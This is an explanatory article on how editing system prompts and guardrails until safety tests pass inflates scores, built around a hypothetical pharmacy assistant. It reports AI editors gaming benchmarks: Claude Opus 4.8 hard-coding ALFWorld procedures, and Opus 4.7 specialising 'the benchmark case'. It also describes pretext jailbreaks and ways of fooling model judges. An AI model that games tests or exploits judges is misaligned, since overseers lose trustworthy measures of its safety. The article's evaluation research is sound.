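# Overfitting to safety tests when developers edit prompts until the tests pass

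## What does it mean to overfit a prompt to safety tests?

In machine learning, a system overfits when it matches the examples used to build it so closely that its score on those examples overstates how well it will do on new ones. The word usually refers to training, in which a program adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. But many companies that build products on a large language model never change the weights. They edit the instructions and filters around the model until the product passes a fixed set of safety tests. These products can still overfit, because developers choose the instructions and filters by looking at the test results. It is harder to say how large the effect is in practice.

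### System prompts, guardrails and tests

A *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user speaks. The software sends it with each request, and users rarely see it. It can be much longer than what they type. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, captured the first request that five coding agents (programs that write and run code using a language model) sent to their models, across 1,886 releases. In one release of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, the user's sentence made up 0.03% of the request, and most of the rest was instructions and descriptions of tools. A single edit to a system prompt can change a model's behavior across many conversations. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, reports that in May 2025 one unreviewed change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, put politically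 charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations.

A *guardrail* is a filter, rule or classifier around the model that blocks or changes inputs or outputs. It might be a simple list of forbidden phrases or a second model that screens every message. Practitioners often also use the word for prohibitions inside the system prompt.

To check whether all this works, developers keep a *test suite*, a fixed collection of test inputs, each with a *judge* that marks the response pass or fail. The judge can be a person, a rule such as "the answer must contain a refusal", or another language model. A pass shows only that the judge accepted the response, and judges have weaknesses. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) lists known biases of model judges, including biases toward long answers and toward confident ones. A sensible suite also contains harmless requests that the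 system must answer, since otherwise a system could score perfectly by refusing everything.

### The editing loop

The developer runs the test suite, reads the failures, writes a patch (one edit to the system prompt or a guardrail in response to a failed test), and runs the suite again. Commey divides this cycle into four phases (define, test, diagnose and fix) and recommends suites of 50 to 200 cases, which are small enough to run on every change. In his safety example, a model gives partial help when a user asks how to hack a neighbour's Wi-Fi. The developer adds an instruction to refuse all requests related to illegal acts and reruns the test, and the model refuses.

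Rerunning the whole suite matters because patches can have side effects. Commey tested hand-written prompt variants on two small open models. When he added generic rules to the end of the user prompt for one model, Qwen 2.5, its passes on a task of answering from cited documents fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. Anthropic gives the same reason for building a suite, writing on its engineering pages that a team without one cannot tell a real regression from noise or check a change against hundreds of scenarios before shipping it.

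Deployers often have to patch the prompt rather than retrain the model because the weights belong to a vendor. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a survey and interview study of deployed systems from April to November 2025, found that 17 of the 20 teams interviewed in depth used closed models and 14 used models without training them further. Teams complained that training takes a lot of work and that they have to redo it when the vendor replaces the underlying model. In 79% of the surveyed systems, people wrote the prompts by hand, sometimes with help from a language model; 9% used an automatic optimiser. Retraining is also becoming less available at OpenAI, which lists 6 January 2027 as the date on which it restricts the creation of self-serve fine-tuning jobs, which let customers train its models further on their own data.

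Speed is the other reason developers put guardrails in the system prompt. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners who build things like banking chatbots and call-centre tools. One had considered separate filters but found them slow, and put the guardrails in the system prompt to respond quickly to new attacks. The same person said three developers would spend an hour or two testing the system with roughly 100 queries, and "if results looked good, we locked in the system prompt." Five interviews can't establish how common this is, but the wider pattern also appears in *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025), where trying out fixes after unwanted behaviour was the most frequent prompt-related task that developers rated, at 81%.

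Not every deployer has a well-kept test suite. Three quarters of the in-depth cases in *Measuring Agents in Production* had no curated task set and relied on user feedback, live comparisons and monitoring. Dingler calls the informal version of the loop "manual overfitting", because the prompt's author adjusts it against a handful of visible inputs and never checks it on others. A fixed suite improves on this by making the score repeatable, but the score can still mislead if the same tests guided the edits.

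### A pharmacy assistant

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about medicines. The developers have 200 safety tests. In some, a user asks for a dangerous dose under a pretext. In others, a user describes a risky combination of drugs, and the assistant should warn them. Others are ordinary questions that the assistant should answer. With the first system prompt, the assistant passes 170 of the 200 tests, or 85%. The developers read the 30 failures and add fifteen patches to the prompt, after which the assistant passes all 200.

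Fifteen patches can fix thirty failures because tests come in families that share a template, tactic or harm, and one patch may fix a whole family. Suppose four of the failed tests ask for a lethal dose "for a novel I'm writing". One possible patch is an instruction never to give lethal doses, whatever the stated purpose. Another is a guardrail that blocks any message containing both the word "novel" and the name of a drug. Either would make all four tests pass. A user who says the dose is for a screenplay gets past the guardrail, but the instruction might still stop them.

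The prompt scores 200 out of 200 whichever patch the developers chose. Its history may not help a later reader work out what each line was for, either. Paixão and colleagues traced revisions in four open-source coding agents and found a documented motive for only 48% of the changes they examined.

### Two ways for a test to leak

The developers of the pharmacy assistant have carried information from the tests into the prompt. *Adaptive overfitting* is the name for the result: a score inflated because earlier results on the same tests shaped the system now being scored. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, define it as overfitting caused by the reuse of a test set, and they state exactly where the usual reasoning breaks. Let *S* be the set of tests and *D* the whole population of inputs from which someone drew them. If a system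 *f* does not depend on *S*, then its score on *S* is a good estimate of its score on *D*, and the estimate gets better as *S* grows. Once people have used results on *S* to choose *f*, that guarantee is gone. Translated from their error rates into pass rates, the quantity of interest is

score on *S* − score on *D*,

which they call the adaptivity gap.

Their *f* is a trained model, but the argument only needs *f* to depend on *S*, whether through the model's weights or through the wording of a prompt. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit for prompts. When a search over prompts for a fixed model reuses the benchmark's own questions, the winning prompt's score may not accurately estimate how it will do on fresh data. This is close to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

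Contamination is a different leak, in which a model's training data includes test material or close copies of it. The information ends up in the weights, usually months before the deployer starts writing the prompt. Keeping tests away from the prompt's authors doesn't help if the model was trained on those tests. Writing new tests avoids contamination, but they start to lose their value as soon as developers edit the prompt to pass them.

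Both differ from *distribution shift*, which occurs when the inputs tested are different in kind from those met in use. If the pharmacy's tests are all in English but a third of its customers write in Spanish, the score is misleading even though nothing has leaked.

### The Aithos study

An experiment that involved no prompt editing by a deployer shows what contamination might look like in a safety test. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View* (2026), by Libert and Henselmans of the Aithos Foundation, uses an insider-trading scenario that Scheurer and colleagues published in November 2023, in which the correct behaviour is to refuse. Libert and Henselmans wrote 200 rewordings with the same meaning, fifty in each of four length classes, and ran each one 100 times on each model. They measured the violation rate, the share of runs in which the model went ahead with the illegal trade.

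Some models did much worse on the published prompt than on other versions, which is the opposite of what we would expect if contamination were like a student seeing the exam paper early. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* reports that Llama 3.3 had a violation rate of over 85% on the published prompt and close to zero on substantially shorter versions. Qwen 3 broke the law in about 31% of runs on the published prompt, at similar rates on versions of about the same length, and almost never on much shorter or much longer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused in every run of every version.

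Aithos suggests that exposure in training created a blind spot around the published text. That might be right. A model that had read about this scenario could have read mostly about GPT-4 committing the offence and hiding it, as it did in the original study. But the evidence for exposure is thin, for several reasons:

- Some older models, Claude Haiku 3 among them, also do worst near the published wording, although their training data should predate it. Aithos concedes that the wording may simply be an unusually effective way to elicit the behaviour. (Researchers who want to demonstrate a failure have every reason to publish a version that produces it.)
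- Scheurer and colleagues released their data with a canary string, a marker that lets trainers filter the material out. In a shorter post, *published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, Aithos calls the cause an open question.
- Wording matters a great deal anyway. In an earlier study of the same scenario, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, found that surface changes alone moved three models from no violations to between 70% and 88%.
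- The sensitivity runs in both directions. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which concerns factual questions, models often failed the original wording of a benchmark item and passed a paraphrase, a pattern that memorisation alone can't explain.

The study is strong evidence that one wording is a poor test of safety, but it is weak evidence about what training on that wording does. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) supports the first point and adds a useful control, which is to rerun the unchanged wording several times to see how often the verdict changes by chance before attributing any change to the rewording. Aithos's 100 runs per version serve the same purpose.

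If contamination caused this result, it can lower a safety score as well as raise it. Adaptive overfitting raises scores much more predictably, because developers keep the edits that raise the score and discard those that lower it.

### Measuring the developer's share

Suppose the pharmacy's developers had set aside a second batch of tests from the same source before they started, and never looked at it while editing the prompt. This batch is a *held-out set*, and the 200 tests they worked with are the *development set*. The *generalisation gap* is the development score minus the held-out score. After the fifteen patches, the assistant scores 100% on the development set and 90% on the held-out set, so the gap is 10 points.

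Not all of those 10 points need come from editing. One batch may happen to be harder than the other, or the model may have met some of the development tests in training. The first prompt helps here. As long as its author had not used the tests to write it, its gap contains the luck of the split and any contamination, but no effect of patching. Running both prompts on both sets, with the same model, gives four numbers:

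| | Development set | Held-out set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 85 | 84 | 1 |
| Final prompt | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Change | +15 | +6 | +9 |

The developer's share is the final gap minus the first gap:

(100 − 90) − (85 − 84) = 9 points.

The development score rose by 15 points, from 85 to 100, while the score on tests that nobody patched against rose by six, from 84 to 90. Six of the 15 points are real improvement in the sense that they also appear on those held-out tests. The other nine, (100 − 85) − (90 − 84), are overfitting. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) plots the same two gains against each other for automatic editing systems, using the tests from the search and a held-out set.

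The fifteen patches were still useful. The pass rate on unseen tests rose from 84% to 90%, so the failure rate fell from 16% to 10%, which is a worthwhile improvement for a pharmacy. But one in ten unseen tests still fails, which the 100% score doesn't show.

Two prompts need to be compared on the same model, and vendors update models, sometimes without much notice. Dingler cites a task on which the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was 84% accurate and the version released that June only 51%. A developer who scores the first prompt in spring and the final one in autumn may be measuring the vendor's changes to the model. It is better to keep the old prompt and run both on the same day.

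Small test sets also make the answer less certain. If the held-out set has 200 tests, a six-point rise is a net change of twelve tests. If sixteen tests went from fail to pass and four went the other way, the standard error on that rise is a little over two points, not counting any uncertainty in the development results. With only a few dozen tests, a difference would be very hard to detect. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompt configurations from an automated search tied at 16 out of 24 on the development examples, then differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out ones.

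### When the measurement fails

The subtraction is valid only if the two sets were comparable before editing began. Teams routinely break this condition, for good reasons. Commey advises adding cases similar to production failures to the suite, and Lee and Kahng built a tool that grows the test set from examples the current prompt gets wrong. Both are sensible ways to find problems, but they remove the comparable baseline that the subtraction needs.

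If the pharmacy had built its development set entirely from questions the first prompt got wrong, that prompt would score 0% on it by construction. Suppose it scored 84% on a held-out set of ordinary questions, and patching raised the two scores to 100% and 90%. The formula would then give (100 − 90) − (0 − 84) = 94 points of "overfitting", which is meaningless. Randomness in the model's answers can cause a subtler version of this error. A question that the first prompt gets right half the time may enter the set because the model got it wrong once. If the developer reruns a set of such questions with the same prompt, the score rises from 0% to about 50%. The held-out score doesn't change, so the developer appears to have overfitted by about 50 points without editing the prompt.

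Developers can fix this by pooling the collected failures, splitting them at random before anyone edits the prompt, and rerunning the original prompt on both halves. The measurement is then valid, but only for inputs like those failures.

A second problem is that scores cannot rise above 100%, which can make overfitting look small. Suppose the first prompt scores 96% on the development set and 84% on the held-out set, and patching raises the scores to 100% and 86%. The gap grows from 12 points to 14, so the measured overfitting is only 2 points, partly because the development score had only four points left to rise. Yet the patches repaired every development failure and only about an eighth of the held-out ones. They are narrower than the patches in the original example, which removed six of the sixteen points of held-out failure. Reporting the share of failures repaired on each set, alongside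 the gap, would show how narrow the patches are.

The measurement also goes wrong when both sets share a quirk that users' questions lack. Ding and colleagues studied three automatic systems that edit the prompts and code around a model whose weights stay fixed. One of their benchmarks was LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions on research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the search, one option was the same stock sentence, which said that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and it was the right answer every time. All three systems wrote this pattern into their edits. The held-out questions had the same quirk, so the trick partly carried over. With one small model, the edited system got all 53 held-out questions that contained the stock sentence right, and 22 of the other 71. A two-prompt comparison would have counted that gain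 as real improvement. The pharmacy would have the same problem if it wrote all its tests from a few templates and then split them at random, since tests from the same template would end up in both sets.

### Two hard cases

A deployer might download a public safety benchmark, use half of it to develop a prompt and hold out the rest, without knowing that the vendor trained the model on all of it. The deployer can still measure overfitting from the prompt edits fairly well by checking how much the gap between the scores on the two halves grows from the original prompt to the edited one. The vendor's training affects both halves about equally, so growth in the gap still reflects the edits. But both scores may be badly wrong as estimates of safety, and this comparison won't reveal that. To find out, the deployer needs new tests written after the system was finalized.

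*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares guard models, which are classifiers trained to spot harmful prompts, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new private ones. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 57.2 points lower on the private prompts. The paper raises contamination as a possible cause. It also notes that the public prompts were openly harmful while the new ones hid the harm in context, so distribution shift could account for much of the drop. Either way, a deployer who used a patched prompt with such a guard model and saw a large gap on new tests would be wrong to blame only the patches, because the original prompt would have shown much of the gap too.

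The separation isn't perfect, because a patch that borrows the benchmark's phrasing might cue a response the model learned in training. The two leaks then interact, and subtraction can't separate their effects. The two-prompt gap also completely misses adaptive overfitting that comes from choosing a model. If a deployer tries eight vendors' models on the suite and keeps the best, both prompts run on the chosen model, so the selection effect cancels out.

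**A program does the editing.** Automatic prompt optimisers propose changes, score them and keep the better ones, with no person reading the failures. This is still adaptive overfitting, because the definition doesn't require a human editor. Earlier test results shaped the prompt now being scored, and the deployed model's weights didn't change.

Overfitting is harder to detect when the editor is a language model that already knows the benchmark. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 edit the systems around smaller models on ALFWorld, a well-known text simulation of household chores. All five of the edited systems in one framework reached 100% on the tests used in the search. They did almost as well on held-out tests, even though the researchers had kept several types of task out of the search. By the two-prompt measure, this looks like almost pure improvement. But when the researchers inspected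 the code, they found that the editor had written in lists of where objects tend to be and fixed procedures for each chore. For the two smallest models, the finished program never called the language model. After auditing the ALFWorld experiments, the researchers attributed 89% of the overall gain to overfitting.

Their explanation is that the editing model had probably memorized the benchmark during its own training. If so, information about the tests passed from the editor's weights into the text and code around a different model. The editor is then contaminated, even though the deployed model's weights may be clean. Human developers can cause the same problem. Someone who has read a public collection of jailbreak prompts before writing the pharmacy's first system prompt has already fitted it to those tests. If the pharmacy then draws both its sets from that collection, the first prompt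 is no longer a baseline unaffected by the tests.

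## How does a score stop measuring safety as patches accumulate?

A test score is a proxy for what the pharmacy's developers want, which is an assistant that behaves safely with real customers. Goodhart's law describes how optimising a proxy can go wrong, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four variants: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. Developers who patch a prompt can run into all of them. They can pick a prompt that scored well by luck, fit a patch to a test's wording, exploit a mistake in the judge, or meet customers who don't behave like the ones in the tests.

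### Picking the luckiest prompt

Suppose the developers write 20 versions of the system prompt and all 20 are equally good, in that each would pass 90% of all the questions the tests came from. On 200 tests, one prompt's score varies around 90% with a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 2.1 points.

The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, the best of the 20 scores should therefore be about 90 + 1.87 × 2.1 ≈ 94%. The developers ship that prompt and report 94%, but it passes 90% of new questions, the same as the other nineteen prompts.

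Assuming that the prompts' errors are independent overstates the winner's advantage. The prompts all run on the same model and are scored on the same tests, so they will tend to fail the same hard questions, and their scores will differ less by chance. If the correlation between any two prompts' errors is 0.75, the winner's expected advantage halves, to about 2 points.

This is regressional Goodhart, which affects every inexact measure. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as M = G + noise, where M is the measured score and G is the true goal. Choosing a high M selects for both a high G and noise that happens to raise the score, so the chosen option's G predictably falls short of its M.

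Zhang and colleagues looked for the effect in automatic prompt searches on mathematics and law questions, using eleven open-weight models. When they scored the winning prompt on the same questions used to pick it, its score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. Not all of that gap is luck, because the reference value is close to a plain average over the shortlisted prompts, and the winner may really be better than average. In a fairer comparison, they repeatedly picked a winner on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half. The same-data score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the score from this split. The pure selection effect here was therefore probably under a point, well below the four points in the independent case.

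Luck can also come from running one prompt many times, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Take a prompt that fails each test 1% of the time, independently. It fails two tests in an average run, but the probability that it passes all 200 is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

Suppose the suite has a 0.134 chance of a perfect score on any single run. If the developers run it ten times in a week, making small edits that have no effect, the probability of at least one perfect score is 1 − (1 − 0.134)¹⁰ ≈ 76%. They will probably credit the perfect score to the last edit they made before that run.

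Automatic retries make this much worse. If the testing software reruns each failed test once, a test counts as failed only when it fails twice, which happens one time in ten thousand. The same prompt then gets 200 out of 200 in 98% of runs. Requiring three perfect runs in a row without retries lowers the probability of passing to about 0.24%.

A 1% failure rate may be optimistic for borderline requests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined how often models switched between refusing and complying when only the random seed changed. The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0 (temperature controls how random the word choice is). The models ran without a system prompt, and the study leaves open whether models of 70 billion parameters or more are as unstable. It recommends at least three samples per test.

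### Fitting a test's wording

The pharmacy's guardrail against messages with both "novel" and a drug's name makes four failing tests pass, which adds two points to the score. The word "novel" correlates with danger in the test suite because the person who wrote those tests chose novel-writing as the pretext, but the correlation is weak outside the suite. The guardrail will miss other pretexts, and it will block a customer who asks about taking ibuprofen for the novel coronavirus. The developers won't notice that mistake unless the suite contains a harmless question of that kind.

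Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart, where an intervention to raise the metric breaks its connection to the goal. In the purest version, which they call metric manipulation, the intervention changes only the metric, as when a teacher alters students' grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a less blatant example. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.

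Commey lists brittle behaviour on paraphrased tests among the symptoms of a prompt that has overfitted its suite. Each narrow patch can look reasonable alone, but the patches accumulate. *SAGE* (2026) shows this happening when a program edits the prompt to improve accuracy rather than safety. SAGE is an automatic prompt optimiser that instructs its editing model to trace every addition to specific errors, write concrete "if X then Y" rules, and keep all the rules it inherits. A careful human team might adopt the same policy. On FiNER, a financial labelling task, the prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) as the optimiser added more rules for telling similar cases apart, and it transferred poorly to the test set. Prompts from two other search methods levelled off near 3,000 tokens.

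On AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate apps, the same optimiser ended up with the shortest prompts, at about 1,500 tokens, because it diagnosed a specific fault. So patching observed errors doesn't always produce many special cases. The result seems to depend on whether the failures share a cause that the editor can find.

### Fitting the judge's errors

Suppose a language model judges the pharmacy's tests, and it sometimes passes a response that states a dangerous dose and then urges the customer to see a doctor. A developer notices that most of the failing responses contain no warning and adds a line to the system prompt, "always end by advising the customer to speak to a pharmacist". Many of the failures turn into passes, even though the responses still state dangerous doses.

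Let *s* be the share of responses that are truly safe, and *b* the share of unsafe responses that the judge passes by mistake. If the judge never fails a safe response, then

score = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

With *s* at 90% and *b* at 5%, the score is 90.5%, so the judge's errors hardly affect it. If the new line raises *b* to 60%, the score rises to 96% although no response is any safer. If the developers checked the judge against human reviewers before the edit, they would have found the 5% error rate and had good reason to trust the judge. A held-out set marked by the same judge doesn't reveal the problem either.

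Extremal Goodhart is the closest of the four variants. The proxy tracks the goal under ordinary conditions, but optimisation pushes the system out of them. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. The pharmacy's judge worked on the responses the old prompt produced.

Errors like this can do more damage than luck. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also starts from M = G + error and shows that the outcome depends on the error's distribution. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality, and M and G are negatively correlated among the top scores.

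Random variation over 200 tests is roughly normal, but a trick that fools the judge can flip dozens of results at once. For example, nineteen prompts might score between 85% and 92% without fooling the judge. A twentieth might be safe on only 80% of the tests, but if its closing advice gets three quarters of its unsafe responses past the judge, it scores 80 + 20 × 0.75 = 95%. Developers who select the prompt with the highest score will then choose this one, even though it is the least safe of the twenty.

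### Users who differ and attackers who adapt

The pharmacy's staff wrote short, complete questions for the test suite. Customers paste in whole prescriptions, misspell drug names, and get to the dangerous question in their twentieth message. If the assistant does worse on such inputs, the score overstated its safety even before any patching. Patching can make the score overstate safety further, because the developers focus on the kinds of question in the suite.

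Attackers also react to what the system does. Someone whose request is refused when it's presented as being for a novel will try a screenplay, then a school project, then a question about a dog that weighs 70 kilos, about as much as a person. The suite usually records only one attempt per test. Suppose an attacker tries 100 rewordings of the prompt with the 1% failure rate, each with an independent 1% chance of working. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Repetition, which helped the developers get a perfect score, also helps the attacker get a dangerous answer. Once the developers block a popular trick, attackers also have a reason to move to tricks that the suite doesn't cover.

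In adversarial Goodhart, an agent whose goals differ from those of the person relying on the metric causes the collapse.

### Where the map is loose

| What goes wrong | Pharmacy example | Closest variant |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing on noise | The best of 20 equally good prompts | Regressional |
| Fitting a test's wording | Blocking the word "novel" | Causal |
| Fitting the judge's errors | Closing advice that gets a dangerous dose past the judge | Extremal |
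| Users who differ or react | The screenplay pretext | Adversarial |

Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that the variants often occur together, and the pharmacy's cases fit them imperfectly:

- Customers who misspell drug names aren't adversaries. Manheim and Garrabrant also define a Goodhart effect as one in which *optimisation* makes the relationship between proxy and goal collapse. If the score was misleading from the start, that is plain distribution shift and no Goodhart effect at all.
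- The closing advice is causal as well as extremal, since the developer intervened on something that affects the judge directly. If the judge's mistakes were random and the developers merely chose the top scorer, the effect would be regressional.
- The word filter may be causal or adversarial depending on who installs it and why. A teacher who alters grades is a causal case if the teacher is also the one relying on them, and a different case if the teacher answers to somebody else. If the pharmacy's managers demand 200 out of 200 before launch and a developer adds the filter to get there, that is a "cobra effect", after the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them.

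*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also objects to the categories themselves. It calls "adversarial" too broad to be very useful and doubts that the original law was about regressional effects. The second objection seems right for the 20 equal prompts, where no relationship collapses and the developers just read too much into a noisy estimate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats the causal variant as a generalisation of the regressional one.

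The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. Using 2,000 tests instead of 200 reduces the lucky winner's expected advantage from 4 points to about 1.3. But extra tests built from the same templates and marked by the same judge do nothing about the word filter or the closing advice.

### What theory guarantees for prompts fixed in advance

Statistical theory does have something to offer on noise. Suppose the *n* tests are independent draws from the population of questions, and the developers write *k* prompts before seeing any results. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that one prompt's score differs from its true pass rate by more than ε to 2·exp(−2ε²*n*). The union bound is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Together, as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set them out, they give

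Pr(any of the *k* scores is off by more than ε) ≤ 2*k* · exp(−2ε²*n*).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln(40*k*) / (2*n*)). With 200 tests, the margin is 9.6 points for one prompt, 12.9 points for 20 and 16.3 points for 1,000. These margins are wide because they hold for any population of questions and cover every prompt at once. But they grow slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of *k*, so a team could compare many prompts without widening the margin much.

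Even this guarantee weakens when many tests come from the same template. If the 200 tests come from 50 templates, and tests within a template pass or fail together, the suite is worth about 50 independent tests. The margin for 20 prompts is then 26 points.

### When each prompt depends on earlier scores

In the editing loop, the second prompt depends on the first one's score, so it also depends on which tests happened to be in the suite. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover a prompt that depends on the tests, so the calculation fails at its first step, which comes before the union bound.

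A weaker version of the argument still works. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a tree of everything an analyst would do. For the pharmacy, the tree starts with the first prompt. That prompt can get any of *n* + 1 scores, from 0 to *n*, and each score leads to a next prompt that the developers would write. Each of those prompts branches in the same way, so after *k* rounds the tree holds at most (*n* + 1)^*k* prompts. Drawing the tree doesn't require seeing the tests, so the union bound applies to every prompt in it, including the ones the developers actually write.

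The logarithm of (*n* + 1)^*k* is *k* times log(*n* + 1), so the guaranteed margin now grows with the square root of *k* instead of the square root of log *k*. For a prompt written after 15 rounds of scores on 200 tests, the margin is 46 points, so a perfect score would guarantee only that the true pass rate is at least 54%.

That might have been a weakness of the proof. Blum and Hardt showed that it isn't, by describing a strategy whose error really does grow with √*k* when the scorer simply reports each score. Translated to the pharmacy, it needs a developer who knows nothing about the tests except the scores. Each test calls for either a refusal or an answer. The developer proceeds as follows:

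1. Write *k* nonsense rules, each of which decides at random whether to refuse a given message, and always decides the same way for the same message.
2. Run each rule on the suite and keep those that score at least 50%.
3. Combine the survivors into one rule that goes with the majority.

Each surviving rule agrees with the right answers slightly more than half the time by luck, with a margin of order 1/√*n*. In the vote, these small advantages add up while the random disagreements partly cancel out, so the combined advantage is of order √(*k*/*n*). With 200 tests, the combined rule should score about 57% if the developer starts from 20 nonsense rules and about 71% if they start from 200. On new questions, either combined rule is right half the time. Choosing only the best of the 200 rules would inflate the score much less, to about 60%.

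Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The final entry scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but stayed at chance on the other 8,000. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) note in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that √(*k*/*n*) is the worst case for any problem with two possible answers, and prove that the worst case is milder when there are many possible answers. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder algorithm, releases a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

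Ordinary patching partly resembles the attack, since developers keep the edits that helped the score and put them all in one prompt, though no pharmacy would tune its prompt the way the attack does. The theorem shows that error *can* grow with √*k*, but how fast it grows in practice has to be measured.

Suites also tend to report more than one score. The pharmacy might have separate scores for overdoses, drug interactions, privacy and over-refusal. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards on which users can weight several criteria however they like. For any fixed number of criteria, the test set needed for a given accuracy grows with log *k*. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to log *k*, the required size grows with √*k*, even under the best possible reporting scheme.

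They then attacked four language model benchmarks by submitting random routers, which send each question to one of two models, and combining the routers by majority vote. In one condition, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw task-by-task scores for every router that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. The attacker's final router came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials with overall scores and 95% of trials with task scores. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than a human team would make, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

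### Developers who read the tests

This theory assumes that developers learn about the tests only through the feedback. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) states this condition in a proof, where the analyst "does not otherwise have access to the sample". The reusable test set proposed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) works only if the analyst accesses it through an algorithm that controls what is returned. In Blum and Hardt's setting, competitors see the questions but not the answers. Withholding the answers achieves little with safety tests, because anyone who reads a request for a lethal dose can tell which response would pass.

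The pharmacy's developers read the tests their assistant failed, so they could pass by adding the answers to the prompt. Suppose the first prompt passes 85% of the 200 tests and would pass 85% of all questions. The developers run the suite once and add thirty lines to the prompt, each with the text of one failed test and an approved reply. If the model follows these lines, it scores 100% on the second run, but its true pass rate is still about 85%, so the score is off by about 15 points. A developer who received the suite in advance could list all 200 tests and score 100% on the first run, however the assistant behaved on other questions. The 9.6-point Hoeffding margin for a single prompt doesn't apply here, because the developer wrote the prompt after seeing the tests. For the same reason, no bound based on the number of runs limits the error once developers have read the tests.

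Dwork and colleagues offer a better way to count. If *b* bits are enough to write down everything the developer has learned from the tests, then there are at most 2^*b* things they could have learned, and the union bound can cover all of them. Fifteen verdicts of "better" or "not better" amount to 15 bits, and the margin for 200 tests is 19 points. At about 570 bits the margin reaches 100 points and the guarantee is empty. A computer needs 570 bits to store 72 characters of plain text, which is shorter than many test questions. Ordinary English is repetitive, so a question carries less information than its stored size, but a developer who has read thirty failures is almost certainly past the limit. (A limit on the length of the prompt gives a different kind of bound, since a short prompt has no room for 200 answers.)

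Few developers would paste the tests into the prompt, but a well-meaning one could write the word filter, which is a milder version of that. Developers also find general faults by reading failures. The instruction never to give lethal doses, whatever the stated purpose, came from the same four tests as the word filter. Both changes lack a mathematical guarantee, so the lack of one is no evidence that a particular prompt has overfitted.

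There is some evidence on what language models do when they can see the tests, but it comes from coding. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) reports that of 229 fixes for real software bugs that passed the visible tests, 50 (22%) failed hidden ones. A model then revised its unsuccessful fixes with the visible tests in view. Another 22 passed, but 14 of those (64%) failed the hidden tests. The second group probably contained harder bugs, so seeing the tests may not explain all of the increase.

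*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) comes closer to a controlled test. Three language models with frozen weights wrote programs for graphics chips, and a simple loop kept each program that ran faster on the tested settings. Nobody asked the models to cheat. Of 53 programs that beat the original on those settings, 16 showed no gain on a held-out setting. Gallego traced two of the 16 to harmless hardware limits and nine to special treatment of the tested settings. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it was specialising "the benchmark case". Compared with the original, its program ran 8 times as fast on the tested settings but 10% slower on the held-out one.

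The instructions for three tasks mistakenly disclosed the held-out setting, and some of the winning programs contained a branch written specially for it. These programs passed the held-out check. Gallego reran the three tasks with and without the disclosure, and all four branches that depended on the disclosure disappeared without it. The overall share of programs that passed didn't change, but one model's result on one task fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times.

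Listing cases did no harm when the model tuned them all equally. On another task, Opus did this with a branch for every size given in the instructions, and its gain carried over to the held-out setting. A pharmacy prompt that lists every dangerous drug combination the shop could sell would also be fine, but one that lists only the combinations in the tests would overfit to them.

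## Do machine learning leaderboards show this kind of overfitting?

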